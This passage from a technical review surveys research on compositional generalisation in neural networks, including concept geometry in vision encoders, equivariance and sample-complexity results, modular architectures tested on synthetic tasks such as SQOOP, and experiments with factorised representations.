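The converse also holds. If two-valued concepts have this geometry, either kind of training set is enough. With ten concepts, an anchor-based set has 11 of the 1,024 combinations. A set chosen without an anchor needs 513. The combinations form 512 pairs that differ only in colour, so any 513 of them must include at least one complete pair. The same is true of every other concept, and one complete pair per concept fixes all the boundaries.

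For k concepts with n values each, an anchor-based set has 1 + k(n − 1) combinations. The same formula gave 298 examples for the three additive modules in the previous section. The guarantee is weaker when concepts have more than two values. Uselis and colleagues show that the parts can be recovered from such a set and used to construct a correct readout, but ordinary training may not find that readout.

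### How many dimensions the embedding needs

Divisibility requires the embedding to have at least as many dimensions as there are concepts (d ≥ k). Each two-valued concept contributes one flat boundary, and together the boundaries must divide the space into at least 2ᵏ regions. Three lines can divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts need eight. Similarly, ten boundaries in nine dimensions produce at most 1,023 of the 1,024 regions that ten concepts need.

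The minimum number of dimensions does not depend on how many values each concept has, because all the values of a concept such as size can lie along a single direction. The minimum rises to 1 + k(n − 1) under a stricter readout, in which the score for "red" must be one fixed number for every red image and another for every other image, and likewise for every other value. For ten concepts with ten values each, that is 91 dimensions instead of 10. Both figures are well below the several hundred dimensions of current vision encoders, but those encoders have to represent far more than ten concepts.

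### How close trained vision models come

Uselis and colleagues looked for this geometry in three families of trained encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. They used test images from three collections in which the concepts vary systematically: simple coloured shapes (dSprites), photographs of objects (MPI3D) and rendered animals (PUG-Animal).

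They estimated the part of the embedding that belongs to a value such as "red" by averaging the embeddings of all the images with that value. They then rebuilt each embedding as a sum of these parts and calculated R², the share of the variation that the sum explained. An exact reconstruction would score 1. The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and an untrained network scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Every trained model scored higher than the untrained one on each collection.

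The untrained network is an important comparison because a middling score can be misleading. In one of the paper's two-dimensional illustrations, an embedding with no information about one of its two concepts still scored 0.564 after whitening, a correction that stops a few dominant directions from inflating the result. Without whitening, it scored 0.991.

They measured angles by the absolute cosine, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for parallel ones. Directions for different concepts averaged 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. Directions within the same concept averaged 0.53 to 0.55. Two randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so near-orthogonality alone is unremarkable in a space this large, but the drop from 0.32 suggests that training pushes concepts apart.

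Models whose embeddings were closer to a sum also did better on new combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. The relationship held on all three collections and with training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where accuracy was already close to perfect. It also appeared when they used CLIP-style text embeddings as readouts without further training. But this is a correlation across models that differ in size, training data and method. No one altered a model's geometry while holding everything else fixed, so better training might have improved both the geometry and the accuracy.

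The theorem applies only to linear readouts on a fixed encoder, so a system with a more flexible readout could handle new combinations without this geometry. Real systems are also unlikely to meet the stability requirement exactly, because training on any permitted set would have to produce the same probabilities. Uselis and colleagues call the requirement an idealisation and leave an approximate version for future work.

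The concept space also has no way to record which attribute belongs to which object. If the embedding of a scene were just the sum of parts for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", a red square beside a blue circle would have the same embedding as a blue square beside a red circle. A representation can therefore meet all three requirements and still fail to distinguish a cat on a person from a person on a cat.

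### Conditions that guarantee success

A necessary condition rules systems out but does not show how to build one that works. Earlier theory had concentrated on sufficient conditions, which guarantee success but which a successful system may not need. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied the opposite task, in which a network receives a description of a scene and has to draw it. They assume that the true image has the form

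f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂), …)

where z₁ describes the first object, φ₁ draws it alone, and C combines the separate drawings into one picture. The learner has to use the same C but can learn the φs from examples.

If the learner then reproduces the training images perfectly, it will also draw every new combination correctly, provided that every version of each object appears in some training image and the images vary enough to reveal each object fully. If a triangle always sits partly behind a circle, for instance, no training image shows the hidden part. The proof also requires smooth functions and one starting point at which the learned and true drawings agree.

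Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on pictures of two overlapping shapes. In most of the training pictures, one shape varied while the other stayed in a standard form. A monolithic network and a compositional one, with about the same number of parameters, both did well on pictures similar to the training ones, with R² scores of 0.948 for the monolithic network and 0.957 for the compositional one. Over all combinations, the compositional network scored 0.951 and the monolithic one scored −0.50, which is worse than drawing the average picture every time. The monolithic network had enough capacity for the task, since it scored 0.931 when its training pictures came from the whole range of combinations.

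Breaking the conditions had the expected effects. When some positions never appeared in training, the network's errors concentrated at exactly those positions. When parts of the rear shape were always hidden, the score over all combinations fell to 0.589. But a version that gave each shape a transparency value scored 0.979, even though no training set could make it meet the second condition. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

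They also require the designer to know how the parts combine and to have a full description of every training image. Wiedemer and colleagues consider the first assumption reasonable for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that does not assume C is known. The condition still requires the network's computations to match the true structure of the task, and it adds requirements on the training data and on how compact the learned representation is.

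### Why images alone do not reveal the factors

The readouts of Uselis and colleagues learn from labels, and the networks of Wiedemer and colleagues learn from full descriptions. A less laborious option would be to let a network discover a factorised representation of shape, colour and size from unlabelled images. Researchers usually call this a disentangled representation. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning one from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions about both the learner and the data.

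Suppose that a program draws shapes whose hue h and size s are independent and follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0. Now define two mixed quantities:

a = (h + s)/√2 and b = (h − s)/√2

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could pick a and b at random, calculate h and s from them, and draw the shape. It would produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so no one could tell from the images which program made them. An encoder that outputs h and s separates the factors of the first program but mixes those of the second.

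The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent, continuously varying factors. For any such set, infinitely many alternative sets mix all the original factors yet produce the same data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data would not help. Unlike the learner in the arithmetic task, this learner could see every possible case and still not know which factors to separate.

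Such methods may still work despite this result. Real images may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit, but something has to supply that bias. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and found that the random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-factorised models without labels. Later experiments tested directly whether a factorised representation is useful once a network has one.

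The mixing of hue and size would not harm a linear readout, because it only rotates the space. The hue and size directions would still be at right angles, although neither would have a component to itself. In this respect, the geometry that Uselis and colleagues describe is less demanding than a factorised representation. For other distributions, the mixing can be nonlinear, and a linear readout could then fail.

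### Building in a symmetry

Designers can avoid some of this uncertainty when they know how a change in the input should affect the output. A function f is equivariant to a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set,

f(gx) = g f(x)

In other words, transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then making the corresponding change to the output. If the output does not change, so that f(gx) = f(x), the function is invariant.

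Convolution, the basic operation of many image-recognition networks, is the standard example. It applies the same small calculation at every position. Take a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 and subtract from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The result is 0, 0, 5, −5, 0, 0. If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the result moves with it and becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, −5, 0. Taking the largest value as a final step gives 5 in both cases, which makes the output invariant.

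Equivariance helps with one kind of new combination. If a network is equivariant to shifts and has seen a triangle only on the left of an image and a circle only on the right, it can recognise the triangle on the right as well. The training examples do not have to show that shape and position vary independently, because this independence is built into the architecture.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) proved in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that building a true symmetry into a linear model reduces its error. They split any function into a symmetric part and a remainder that averages to zero over the transformations. Suppose the true function is x², which is the same for x and −x, and a learner arrives at x² + 0.3x. Averaging its predictions for x and −x cancels the 0.3x and leaves x². The true function has no such remainder, so removing any remainder from the learned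 function can only reduce error. The proof requires the inputs to be distributed symmetrically, so that x and −x are equally common.

For a linear model with d normally distributed inputs, one output and n training examples, where n is greater than d + 1, the average reduction in test error is

σ² × (d − q)/(n − d − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the training answers, and q is the number of free parameters that the symmetry leaves. If the order of ten inputs makes no difference, a linear function can depend only on their sum, so q is 1. With 20 examples, the symmetry reduces the error by σ², and with 100 examples by about a tenth of that. In this setting the benefit is always positive but shrinks as the number of examples grows.

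Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, expressed the gain in numbers of examples. Kernel regression predicts from similarities between inputs, and some neural networks behave much like it. For a given level of noise, its error falls in proportion to

(V/n)^(s/(s + d/2))

where s measures the smoothness of the target. The other two quantities, V and d, are the volume and dimension of the input space once inputs that the symmetry treats as equivalent count as one. A finite set of transformations divides V by its size. A square has eight rotations and reflections, so 1,000 examples become as informative as 8,000. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) adds that, for the kernels it studies, the gain approaches the full size of the set only as the number of examples grows.

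A continuous symmetry can also lower d. If a quantity on the surface of a globe depends only on latitude, a learner that ignores longitude has one dimension to deal with instead of two. When s is 2, reducing the error tenfold takes this learner about 18 times as many examples, compared with 32 times for a learner without the symmetry. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove that no other method could improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. The proofs do not cover large neural networks trained in the ordinary way, and comparing equivariant models with others as datasets grow requires scaling studies.

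### When the symmetry is false

In the arithmetic task, a learner that ignores the order of the numbers can infer 7 times 3 from 3 times 7. If the task is subtraction, the same assumption causes errors that more training can't remove. The learner must give the same answer to 7 − 3 and 3 − 7, when the correct answers are 4 and −4. Its best choice is 0, which gives a squared error of 16 on each. Subtraction does have a symmetry, but an equivariant one, in which swapping the inputs reverses the sign of the output.

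Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, turned this into a general lower limit on error. For classification, they group the inputs that the model has to treat alike. The model can give each group only one label, so at best it picks the most common correct label and gets the other cases wrong. For numerical answers, the minimum error is the average variance of the correct answers within the groups. More data cannot reduce either limit. By contrast, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) notes that a sufficiently flexible model without the constraint can in principle reach any required accuracy.

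A network can be less accurate if it is built with a symmetry that the task lacks. Wang and colleagues trained a network on printed digits and constrained it to give the same answer for all eight rotations and reflections of an image. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and the two digits make up a fifth of the data, so the network should get half of these wrong and reach at most 90% accuracy overall. It reached 92.5%, probably because a rotated 9 is not quite identical to a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary convolutional network reached 96.6%. On the digit 6 alone, the constrained network scored 63.1% and the ordinary one 94.9%. The constraint did less harm where the symmetry was true, and on the digit 8 the constrained network did better, with 95.9% against 93.7%.

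A symmetry can also be neither true nor false of the data, because the transformed inputs never occur in it. Earlier work by Wang and others found that building in such a symmetry sometimes improves performance but can also hide useful information. In one simulated task, a robot had to push one object left and another right in a workspace whose two sides were different shades of grey. A network that treated mirror images as equivalent could tell left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, while an ordinary convolutional network, which could distinguish the sides directly, succeeded in 99.5%.

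## Experiments with modules on tasks of known structure

Modules, like built-in symmetries, help only if they fit the task. The fit is hard to check with photographs or ordinary text, because nobody knows how the task divides into parts. Researchers therefore often generate synthetic tasks from rules they choose. They can then compare each module's activity with the rule behind each example. They can also build the correct division into one network and measure how much better it does than a network that has to find the division during training.

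### Four systems and up to 32 rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, carried out the first large study of this kind. As in the arithmetic task, each example consists of some inputs and a code for the rule that turns them into an answer. In the simplest version the inputs are two random numbers, and the answer is

y = α·x₁ + β·x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. If one rule is 2x₁ − x₂ and another is x₁ + 3x₂, the inputs 1 and 2 should produce either 0 or 7, depending on the code. In other versions the inputs were sequences, and the rule determined which items to look up and combine, or how a running state changed from one step to the next.

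Mittal and colleagues compared four systems with roughly equal numbers of parameters. Each modular system had as many modules as there were rules.

| System | What sets each module's share of the answer |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | No separate modules |
| Modular | The modules themselves, using the inputs and the code |
| Modular, routed by rule | A router that receives only the code |
| Perfectly assigned | The designer, who gives each rule its own module |

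With enough capacity, the monolithic network can compute anything that the other three can. Any advantage for modules would therefore come from what training finds, not from what the networks can represent. The study covered about 20,000 trained models. They spanned five rule counts from 2 to 32 and five network sizes, with five random sets of rules for each setting and five training runs for each set.

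### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Modules can go wrong by standing idle or by all doing the same work. Mittal and colleagues call the first problem collapse. For R equally common rules and R modules, one of their measures is

collapse = 1 − R × (the least-used module's share of the work)

This is 0 if the load is even and 1 if some module does nothing. To detect modules that all do the same work, they used the mutual information I between modules and rules, which is how much the choice of module reveals about the rule:

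failure to specialise = 1 − I / log R

This measure is 0 if each module handles exactly one rule, and 1 if the choice of module is independent of the rule. The table shows both measures for an arithmetic system with two modules, A and B, and equal numbers of sums and products.

| Division of work | Collapse | Failure to specialise |
|---|---|---|
| A does the sums, B does the products | 0 | 0 |
| A does the sums, both share the products equally | 0.5 | 0.69 |
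| Both share every problem equally | 0 | 1 |
| A does everything | 1 | 1 |

A system that shares every problem among its modules has no collapse, even though the modules have not specialised. Mittal and colleagues confirmed this with a baseline that activated modules at random.

Their other measures of specialisation showed the same pattern. One measured how far the system's division of work was from the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Another measured how closely each module's share of the work followed changes in how common the rules were.

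### What perfect assignment was worth

The perfectly assigned system performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Its advantage was substantial when there were many rules, but when there were only a few, the monolithic network often did about as well as the modular systems and sometimes better.

The ordinary modular system usually beat the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin. It showed both collapse and poor specialisation, and both grew worse as the number of rules increased. Routing by the code alone reduced the collapse and slightly improved specialisation. But these modules were still far from a one-to-one division of the rules, even though the code identified the right rule in every example.

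The training objective may partly explain the poor results. Mittal and colleagues trained the modules by comparing their blended output with the correct answer. Jacobs and colleagues had abandoned this approach in 1991 because it led many modules to contribute to every case. Mittal and colleagues also used standard training settings instead of tuning them for each system, and did not test routers that choose a single module. Their results show that this common way of training modules works poorly, but a better one might exist.

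The study also did not test modules with limited training data, where their theoretical advantage is clearest. The sample-complexity theorem of Boopathy and colleagues concerns reducing the number of examples a system needs. In the study, every training step used new examples, about 25.6 million in all for the simplest task, so a system that needed fewer benefited little. The tests outside the training distribution were also mild. They used more widely spread inputs, or sequences of 3 to 30 items after training on 10, and the results largely followed those on familiar data. Training included every rule, and no test required a new combination of rules.

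A smaller experiment shows that a correct division can speed up learning. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network received two numbers, x and y, and had to return their squares. The value of y was zero in 99% of cases, so only about ten of the 1,000 training examples could help the network learn to square it. In almost all of 100 runs, the network took at least twice as long to learn y² as x². Splitting it into two unconnected networks, one for each number, made training faster. The designer could do this only because each square depends on just one of the numbers.

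### Getting modules to specialise

Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular systems need some further inductive bias to specialise well, and later work has suggested several. As the section on sample complexity described, Boopathy and colleagues gave modules better starting projections, and Schug and colleagues showed that the choice of training tasks can determine whether a learner recovers the right modules. Module depth seems to matter too. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports that when the modules were too shallow, the layers after them took over part of the work.

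Another option is to make modules compete. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux, 2026) switched modules off at random during training, added two objectives that control how the router spreads its choices, and made the modules share a fixed budget of capacity. On two collections of photographs, ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, the modules specialised without labels assigning images to modules. Adding modules split the existing groups of images into finer ones that still made sense.

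This result is more encouraging than the 2022 results, but the two are hard to compare because the rules that produced the photographs are not known. Rossigneux can therefore show that the modules divide images into meaningful groups, but not that a perfectly assigned system would divide them the same way.

### Knowing which parts repeat

A designer may know much or little about a task, so it matters which knowledge is worth building in. *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) describes natural tasks as hierarchies of simpler functions. Each function has its own set of inputs, and later stages of the computation can use its output more than once.

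In *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) compared networks that incorporate different amounts of knowledge about a task's modular structure. The networks ranged from an ordinary dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, to a hierarchy of modules that the network could reuse. Reusing modules significantly improved learning speed and generalisation, and was particularly valuable when data were scarce.

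Reusing a module could greatly reduce how much a system has to learn. Suppose the task is to compute a × b + c × d + e × f, where each letter is a whole number from 1 to 10. Three separate multiplication modules have to learn 100 products each, or 300 in total. A single module used three times has to learn only 100, and every training example gives it practice on three of them. It can also apply a product it has learned only from a × b when computing e × f.

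Reusing a module takes more knowledge than dividing a task, because the designer has to know that two parts of the task are the same as well as where one ends and the other begins. Patil and colleagues used simple tasks for which they had this knowledge.

### SQOOP: new pairs of familiar objects

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) designed a test of compositional generalisation called SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs). A model receives a small image containing five letters or digits in random positions and must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an A to the left of a B. The 36 objects and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) give 5,040 possible questions.

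The model cannot succeed just by checking that both objects are present, because they always are. When the correct answer is "no", the image also contains some other object to the right of the A and some other object to the left of the B. The model has to find the two objects named in the question and compare their positions.

The difficulty depends on pair variety, the number of different right-hand objects that appear with each left-hand object in training. At a pair variety of 1, a model might see questions about A and B but never about A and C. It trains on 144 questions and must answer the other 4,896. Every training set has about a million examples, so the easier versions have more distinct questions but not more data.

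Bahdanau and colleagues compared general-purpose networks with neural module networks, which assemble smaller modules into a network for each question. Their module networks used three modules of the same form, with parameters set by the words of the question. In the tree layout, one module receives the image and the word "A", another receives the image and the word "B", and a third combines their outputs according to the relation between A and B. In the chain layout, the module for "A" passes its output to the module for "B", which passes its output to the module for the relation.

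The table gives error rates at a pair variety of 1, where guessing would be wrong half the time. FiLM and MAC are general-purpose networks for answering questions about images. Where the table shows two figures, they are for two different module designs.

| System | Errors on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Modules in a tree, all structure supplied | Close to 0% |
| Modules in a chain, all structure supplied | Close to 50% |
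| Tree supplied, assignment of words learned | 27.2% |
| Layout learned, starting at 50% tree | 0.8% or 1.6% |
| Layout learned, starting at 10% tree | 31.9% or 47.5% |
| MAC | 13.7% |
| FiLM | 34.7% |

The tree and the chain used the same modules and the same words, so the difference came entirely from how the modules were connected. The chain could learn the task easily when training included every pair. It may have failed on new pairs because its second module always works on the output of the first. If "A" has only appeared with "B", the module for "B" can learn to depend on traces of "A" and then fail when it receives the output for "C". The tree prevents this by locating the two objects separately.

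On SQOOP, the module networks that learned their layout made few errors when they started from even odds between the tree and the chain. Those that learned which words to assign to each module did poorly at a pair variety of 1, but at a pair variety of 2 nine out of ten runs were almost perfect, compared with one out of ten for MAC. These results are more mixed than Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) suggest in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, which cites this study as showing that module networks generalise well on SQOOP only when a designer supplies both the layout and the assignment of words to modules.

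These networks succeeded with incomplete prior knowledge of the structure, but they still needed a good deal of it. The networks that learned a layout chose between only two, and Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even a 10% chance of starting with the right layout would be lucky in a realistic task. In each experiment, they also supplied the part of the structure that the network was not learning.

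A general-purpose network sometimes also found the division by itself. In 3 of 15 runs at a pair variety of 1, MAC had an error rate of only about 0.5%. In those runs, some of its units had come to focus consistently on the left-hand object and others on the right-hand one.

A follow-up, *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), examined how finely to divide a network into modules. It compared a network that had a separate middle-stage module for each subtask with one that used a single middle-stage module for all of them. Both were nearly perfect when each image contained five objects. With only two objects per image, the training data contained stronger accidental associations between objects, and the network with separate modules did significantly better. Both networks used the same image-processing and answer-producing stages for all subtasks,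 so the better design was only partly modular.

### SyncNet: does it matter how modules communicate?

Willems and colleagues used SQOOP in 2026 to test a network that has to learn how to divide the work among its modules. Their system, SyncNet, assigns different regions of the image to different modules, which then exchange messages over several steps. A separate "head" module gives the answer. It receives the question but not the image, so it gets all its information about the image from the other modules.

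Each module has a phase, a direction that controls which messages it receives. Module k receives

rₖ = (1/M) × Σ mⱼ cos θⱼₖ

where M is the number of modules apart from the head, mⱼ is the message from module j, and θⱼₖ is the angle between the two modules' phases. The sum covers every module except k itself. A message arrives at full strength if the phases match, at half strength if they are 60 degrees apart, and not at all if they are at right angles. The phases change as the modules work, so the pattern of communication changes too. The idea comes from a disputed theory in neuroscience, according to which groups of neurons communicate better when their rhythms are synchronised.

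SyncNet had the highest accuracy of the models in the comparison at the three lowest pair varieties.

| Pair variety | SyncNet | Lead over the next best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 81.1% | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 96.3% | 5.9 points |

At higher pair varieties, several of the other models did about as well as SyncNet. The comparison did not include MAC or a neural module network. In Bahdanau and colleagues' experiments, MAC averaged 86.3% at a pair variety of 1, and the tree of modules was almost perfect. Training differed between the two sets of experiments, so their results are only roughly comparable, but SyncNet's result does not appear to be the best on this test and is well short of what a correct layout can achieve.

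Willems and colleagues then replaced parts of SyncNet and trained each new version from scratch. A version without phases, in which modules chose messages by their content, scored 72.5% at a pair variety of 1, practically the same as the original, so synchrony was not necessary. When all the modules shared one set of weights for updating their states, accuracy fell to 67.0%, slightly below the best competing model's 67.8%. This suggests that SyncNet's lead depended on having separate modules.

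The drop from 72.9% to 67.0% is weaker evidence than it may appear. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the runs with shared weights had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The version with shared weights also had fewer parameters, and Willems and colleagues did not enlarge it to compensate.

Interfering with trained networks gave clearer evidence of specialisation. Swapping the regions that different modules handled, along with their phases, reduced accuracy by 23.2 points, to the level of guessing. Swapping the phases alone reduced it by only 1.9 points. The modules were therefore not interchangeable, but these tests do not show what each one computed or whether it could do the same job in another task.

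SyncNet did less well on Sort-of-CLEVR, a test of reasoning about simple scenes that does not hold back any combinations. On questions that involve three objects, it scored 78.9%, compared with 87.6% for FiLM. Willems and colleagues attribute this to the single shared channel, which limits SyncNet more when the answer requires information from more objects.

### Separating belief from action and value

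*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) studied a reinforcement learning task, in which the learner acts and receives only occasional rewards, whereas SQOOP has a fixed set of questions with known answers. An artificial agent had to steer towards a target that appeared for only 0.3 seconds. There were no landmarks, so the agent had to track its position from its joystick movements and noisy observations of its speed. It earned a reward if it stopped within 65 centimetres of the target. Macaques had already learned the same task.

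Each agent had an actor, which chose the movements, and a critic, which estimated how much reward a movement would eventually bring. The critic's estimates trained the actor. Both needed a belief, an internal estimate of the agent's location. In the monolithic version, a single network computed the belief along with the action or reward estimate. In the modular version, a network with memory computed the belief and passed it to a second network, which had no memory.

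Zhang and colleagues also withheld the proposed movement from the critic's belief module. That module could not compute the movement's value without this information, so the value module had to compute it. Jarvis and colleagues had likewise found that a module specialised fully only when it received no inputs irrelevant to its job.

Agents with modular critics learned to reach the target more quickly. Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained agents with joystick settings that made them move 1.5 or 2 times as fast, and with unexpected pushes that knocked them off course. The agents could not learn during these tests. Those with modular critics made smaller errors, and fully modular agents were about as accurate as the monkeys at the new joystick settings.

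The explanation lies in how the agents estimated their speed. During training, predictions based on joystick movements had a typical error of 0.2 (as a fraction of top speed), while observations had a typical error of 0.1. The best way to combine them gives the observation a weight of

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8

The modular agents came close to this rule, whereas agents with monolithic critics relied too heavily on predictions. For example, if a new joystick setting doubles an agent's speed from 100 to 200 centimetres per second, the agent still predicts 100 but observes about 200. If it gives the observation a weight of 0.8, it estimates its speed at 180, but with a weight of 0.2 it estimates only 120 and is likely to overshoot the target.

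The modular agents thus generalised well because they had learned in training to trust observations, which also suited the new tests. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training agents with different amounts of noise. Modular agents trained with unreliable observations learned to trust predictions instead and did worse on the same tests. In a different test, where observations were much noisier than predictions, the monolithic agent did better than the modular one.

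Training for ten times as many trials reduced the gap. Monolithic agents then weighted the two sources correctly but still generalised less well than modular ones. Dividing the critic into modules was not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues built a critic with the same two kinds of module but gave the proposed movement to both, so that either could help to compute the value. This critic did no better than the monolithic one. All the networks had similar numbers of parameters.

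### Tasks that divide cleanly

All of these researchers chose tasks whose structure they could describe exactly. Mittal and colleagues included a code for the rule in every example and made all the rules equally common. With one module per rule, the correct load was therefore an even one, so load balancing could not conflict with specialisation the way it did when nine in ten arithmetic problems were sums. They also did not have to decide how many modules to use. In SQOOP, every question has the same form and every word has only one role.

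In ordinary language, a word's meaning can depend on the words around it. Red hair is a different colour from a red fire engine, so a module that interpreted "red" without any information about the noun would often be wrong. A designer could let the modules exchange that information, but they would then be less separate, and it is unclear how much exchange would be too much. A test of A's and B's gives little guidance on this, because an A looks the same whatever is next to it.

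Experiments on tasks of known structure measure how much a useful division helps when one exists and how often training finds it, but they cannot show how many practical tasks have one. A researcher who wanted to favour monolithic networks could choose tasks in which every input affects the role of every other, and the no-free-lunch argument gives no reason to regard either choice as more typical. The SyncNet experiments were also limited in size. Each took about 45 minutes on a single graphics processor, and Willems and colleagues say that they have no evidence about larger systems.

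Real datasets also contain shortcuts that a synthetic task can exclude. Bahdanau and colleagues mention models that answered "snow" when asked what covered the ground, regardless of the picture, because "snow" was the most common answer in training. A network with a correct layout could learn the same shortcut, much as the "red" module described earlier could rely on a Ferrari logo.

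## Experiments with specialised representations

Researchers usually test specialised representations on synthetic data too. A program generates each image from a list of features, so researchers know what a good encoding should contain. Many of these experiments concern factorised representations, which encode features such as shape and position separately. One might expect a network with such a representation to draw a square in a place where it has only seen hearts.

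### Combinations left out of training

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested this expectation with variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Some versions add a training penalty that pushes the numbers to vary independently, which encourages a factorised code. Some models trained on dSprites, a set of black-and-white figures that differ in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Others trained on 3D Shapes, which shows coloured objects in coloured rooms.

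The training sets left out images in three ways. The table describes the dSprites versions.

| Test | Images missing from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all five features | Small ellipses in one corner, within one range of rotations | All models succeeded |
| Every image with a certain pair of features | Squares in the right half | All models failed |
| A whole range of one feature | Any shape in the right half | All models failed |

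Only the first two tests measure compositional generalisation, because in the third the models never saw the missing positions. The first two also differ greatly in difficulty. Dividing each feature into three ranges gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations, and the first test removed one of them. The second removed about a sixth of all images.

Montero and colleagues measured how accurately each model rebuilt the missing images. They also measured how factorised each model's code was by predicting each true feature from the code and checking whether each number in the code mattered for only one feature. The codes varied widely in how factorised they were, but a more factorised code did not make a model better at rebuilding the missing combinations.

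No model learned a perfectly factorised code, so the researchers also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true features. Its average error was lower, but it still could not draw squares on the right. They also trained a model on a task that explicitly required recombination, such as taking the shape from one image and everything else from another, but this did not help. This model's error (a negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better) was 50 on training images and 346 when the test required a pair of features missing from training.

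Montero and colleagues concluded that the models relied on similarity to training images. A small ellipse left out of training still has close neighbours in the training set, including slightly larger ellipses in the same corner, while a square on the far right has none. Models with more factorised codes tended to replace the square with the most similar shape they had seen at that position, while the others often drew a blob in the right place.

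A factorised code specifies which shape to draw and where, but it does not determine how the decoder uses that information. If the training images show squares only on the left, a decoder that draws squares wherever the code specifies and one that draws them only on the left would both fit those images perfectly. The decoder therefore needs an inductive bias of its own. The successful network in the experiment by Wiedemer and colleagues had one because its designers built in the way separate drawings combine into a picture.

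### Where the factors become mixed again

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) located the failure more precisely in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. They trained networks to draw a blurred dot at a given pair of coordinates, x and y, but left a block of positions in the middle of the image out of the training set. If the coordinates ran from 1 to 9 and the missing block covered 4 to 6 in both directions, the network would have seen dots with x = 5 and dots with y = 5, but never a dot at (5, 5).

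When asked for a dot in the missing block, the networks drew several dots. They were in effect blending training images that had the right x with others that had the right y. Liang and colleagues compared this behaviour with a simple measure of similarity between two positions:

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ

Here κₓ is 1 if the x coordinates match and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ does the same for y. Two positions therefore have a similarity of 1 if either coordinate matches. For example, (5, 5) and (5, 1) have a similarity of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, even though their dots belong in different places. The similarities among the networks' drawings roughly followed this pattern.

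The coordinates entered the networks separately but became increasingly mixed in later layers. The networks did much better when changes to the architecture, or specially chosen training data, forced them to turn each coordinate into a pattern in the image. For example, a vertical stripe at x = 5 and a horizontal stripe at y = 5 cross where the dot belongs. The networks could then place dots in the missing block after training on relatively little data.

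Encoders can also fail on new combinations. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined models whose codes were almost perfectly factorised on the training images. When shown a square on the right, a combination missing from training, the encoder often gave it a code close to that of a familiar combination. The rebuilt image then had the correct position but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse. The same happened with missing combinations of shape and colour in 3D Shapes, and to a lesser extent with photographs and renderings of objects. A high factorisation score on familiar images therefore does not guarantee that the code stays factorised for new combinations, as the theory in the earlier section requires.

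Training on labelled features does not remove the problem. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image classifiers to name the features of each image. They graded difficulty by how many features a test image shares with its closest training image. If the test image is a small blue cube and training included small red cubes, which share its size and shape, a network that treats "small cube" as a single unit can still succeed. If training included no small cubes, blue cubes or small blue objects, the network has to separate all three features.

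On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most classifiers were almost perfect on the easier combinations but struggled on the hardest ones. Training for up to 240 times as many steps produced similar results. This difference in difficulty may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about factorised representations, since some had left out only a small part of the possible combinations.

Theorists are still working out when a factorised representation is enough. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) identified several ways networks can fail despite having one. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) treats interacting features as the hard case. Shape and rotation interact, for instance, because the effect of turning an object depends on its shape. A quarter turn changes how an ellipse looks but leaves a square unchanged.

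### One vector per object

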